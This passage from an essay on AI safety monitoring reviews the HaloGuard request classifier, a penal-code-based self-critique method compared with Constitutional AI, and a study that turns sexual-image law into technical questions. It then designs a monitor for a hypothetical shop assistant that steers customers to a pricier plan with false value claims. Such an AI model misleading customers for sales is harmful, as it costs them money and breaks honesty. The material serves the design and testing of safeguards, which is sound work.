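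On seven public benchmarks, the smaller model had an average F1 of 90.9%. It missed 9.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The larger model had an F1 of 92.0% and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless requests. The smaller one also had the best average F1 of the open models tested, some of which were over thirty times its size. These figures don't isolate the effect of the paired examples, because the training data also included adversarial requests and 46 languages.

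The developers examined the remaining errors and concluded that most of the apparent misses were labeling mistakes in the benchmarks. They may well be right. It also means the benchmarks and the written policy define harm differently, so an operator with a third definition could get quite different error rates.

HaloGuard could help catch the request about the neighbour's brakes, but not steering. This release checks only the user's request, and steering occurs in the answer, which can follow a harmless request such as "Which bike should I rent for my commute?"

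### Giving a model the penal code

Instead of writing a new policy, an operator could give a model existing statutes. Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, tested this with articles from the French penal code:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted each request into one or more of five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of a vulnerable person.
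2. The model under test answered the request without any guidance.
3. It then received the penal code articles for that theme and critiqued its own answer, looking for anything that could lead to a violation.
4. It rewrote the answer to remove harmful or unlawful content.

They compared this with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method, in which a model critiques and revises its answers using written principles. They ran four rounds of critique and revision for Constitutional AI and one for the statutes. The 1,000 requests came from a set written to get around models' safety training. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful.

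| Model | Original answers | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the rates were higher but the ranking was the same. The statutory method also took less than half as long.

It is less certain that the law produced the improvement. The statutory method's final instruction also banned anything that could encourage harmful or unethical acts, even in fiction. A model might do nearly as well with that instruction but without the statutes. Delage and colleagues leave open whether naming the themes would be enough, though they report preliminary signs that the full articles help, particularly with weaker models.

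The experiment does not measure false alarms either, because it included no ordinary requests. The judges gave each method a second score that was supposed to drop if an answer became evasive or useless. But for every model and both judges, that score is exactly 100% minus the share of harmful answers, so it adds no evidence about usefulness. A method that refused every question about locks, knives or bank accounts could have scored very well.

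Coverage depends on the five themes and on which articles the researchers chose for each. Requests about assisted murder and invented historical events fell outside all five, so the method could not assess them. The article on endangering other people is listed under fraud, so the method would not retrieve it for a request classified only as violence. The violence articles would probably be enough for the brakes case. Steering a customer to a more expensive plan is not a crime unless it amounts to fraud, so these statutes would not cover it either.

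### Turning a statute into technical questions

Delage and colleagues gave models the statutes as written. Another approach is to look for where a statute depends on something nobody can yet measure. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) does this for sexual images made with AI, including intimate images of adults who did not consent.

They examined the law of England and Wales and of the United States, and divided it by the act it covers, such as creating, possessing or distributing an image, or supplying a tool to make one. Where the law depended on a technical judgement that existing methods could not clearly provide, they wrote an open question. They labelled each question by its purpose (interpreting the law, preventing harm or enforcing the law) and by where in an AI system somebody could answer it.

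Whether an image shows a real, identifiable person can decide whether there was an offence, because these laws do not cover intimate images of fictional adults. But official guidance does not specify how closely the image must resemble the person. Software can compare faces and apply a threshold, but in one study that Mai and colleagues cite, the matches included images with no visible face. People also judge identity differently from software. A monitor with a precise threshold would therefore give consistent answers to a question that the law has not settled.

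The wording of a law on tools strongly affects what a monitor can check. English law on image generators depends on the maker's intention, as does the Texas law, which requires abuse to be the sole intent. Minnesota instead prohibits the owner of a service from letting users "nudify" an image of an identifiable person. An inspector can test what a service does by using it, but needs evidence such as emails or advertisements to establish intention.

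Mai and colleagues propose research and do not test a detector, so they report no error rates, and they cover only two jurisdictions. But an operator can use their method for any law by listing, phrase by phrase, what someone would have to measure to apply it. For misleading practices, "false information" requires a record of the truth, and "likely to change the average consumer's decision" requires evidence about how typical customers behave.

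### A procedure for selecting a test

The procedure proposed below combines these lessons from the laws and experiments above. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Name the harm, including who suffers it and how.
2. List what the monitor can see, and what the operator could add.
3. Choose the test whose deciding facts are on that list.
4. Write the exceptions, with a limit on each.
5. Measure both kinds of error on realistic cases.

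The order matters, because an operator who starts with a famous test will tend to redefine the harm to suit it.

### The shop assistant that steers customers

In the bike shop, the commuter with a six-kilometre ride asks for a plan, and the assistant recommends the €59-a-month plan when the €45 one would do. The harm is that a customer pays for more than they need because the assistant misled them. This commuter loses €168 over twelve months.

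The monitor can read the conversation, and the shop can give it the sales instructions and the details of each plan. It will still lack information about needs the customer never mentioned and what the customer would have chosen without the sales pitch.

A loss of €168 is probably too small for the AI Act's ban. The FTC test would require knowing the shop's total effect on its customers, who could avoid the loss fairly easily if the website lists all the plans side by side. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits best because the monitor can check the assistant's statements against the price list and consider a typical customer instead of guessing this customer's private preferences.

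The Directive does not oblige a shop to mention its cheapest product, so silence about the €45 plan may be lawful. But once the assistant states that the €59 plan is the best value for a short commute, it has made a claim that may be false. A workable rule would have two triggers:

- The assistant presents a plan as the most suitable or the best value, although a cheaper plan meets every need the customer has stated.
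- The assistant recommends a plan before asking about the length of the ride, how often the customer rides, and their budget.

The second trigger deals with an assistant that steers people through its choice of questions. It probably goes further than the law requires, but it brings a missing fact into the conversation, where the monitor can use it.

The rule also needs exceptions. The monitor should not flag a recommendation if the assistant also named the cheaper plan and its price, or if the customer wanted something that only the more expensive plan offers. Nor should it flag general praise such as "a lovely bike to ride". None of these exceptions should apply if the assistant created the need with a false statement, for example by telling the commuter that a six-kilometre ride requires the largest battery.

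If a bike manufacturer pays for the shop's assistant to recommend its models first, the shop needs another rule. The Directive's black list bans showing search results without disclosing payment for a higher ranking. It is uncertain whether an assistant's recommendation counts as a search result, but the monitor can check the shop's contracts for such payments, and the shop can disclose the payments.

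To test the rule, the shop could borrow HaloGuard's method and write pairs of conversations that differ in one deciding fact. For example, the customer rides six kilometres in one conversation and sixty in the other. The assistant gives the same recommendation in both, but only the customer with the short ride could manage with the cheaper plan. If a monitor gives both conversations the same verdict, that verdict depends on the sales language and not on the customer's needs.

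Written pairs can't show how often the monitor will be wrong in practice. Suppose 3% of real recommendations are misleading, and the monitor catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 recommendations, it would flag 24 misleading ones and about 49 acceptable ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms. That rate is tolerable if a flag only makes the assistant add "the €45 plan also covers your ride", but it makes flags a poor basis for blocking the conversation.

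Measuring recall from real conversations alone would be expensive. If 3% of them contain a misleading recommendation, the shop would have to label about 2,000 to find 60, and even with 60, a measured recall of 80% could easily mean a true recall of 70% or 90%. The shop could instead measure recall by sending in test customers with known needs, and count false alarms in a random sample of real conversations.

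The shop still needs evidence about the average consumer's decision. It could switch off the sales instructions for a random half of its customers and compare what the two groups rent. If 30% choose the €59 plan without the instructions and 45% with them, about a third of those who took the plan with the instructions would probably have chosen differently without them. The monitor couldn't identify those customers, but the shop would know that its instructions change what people rent.
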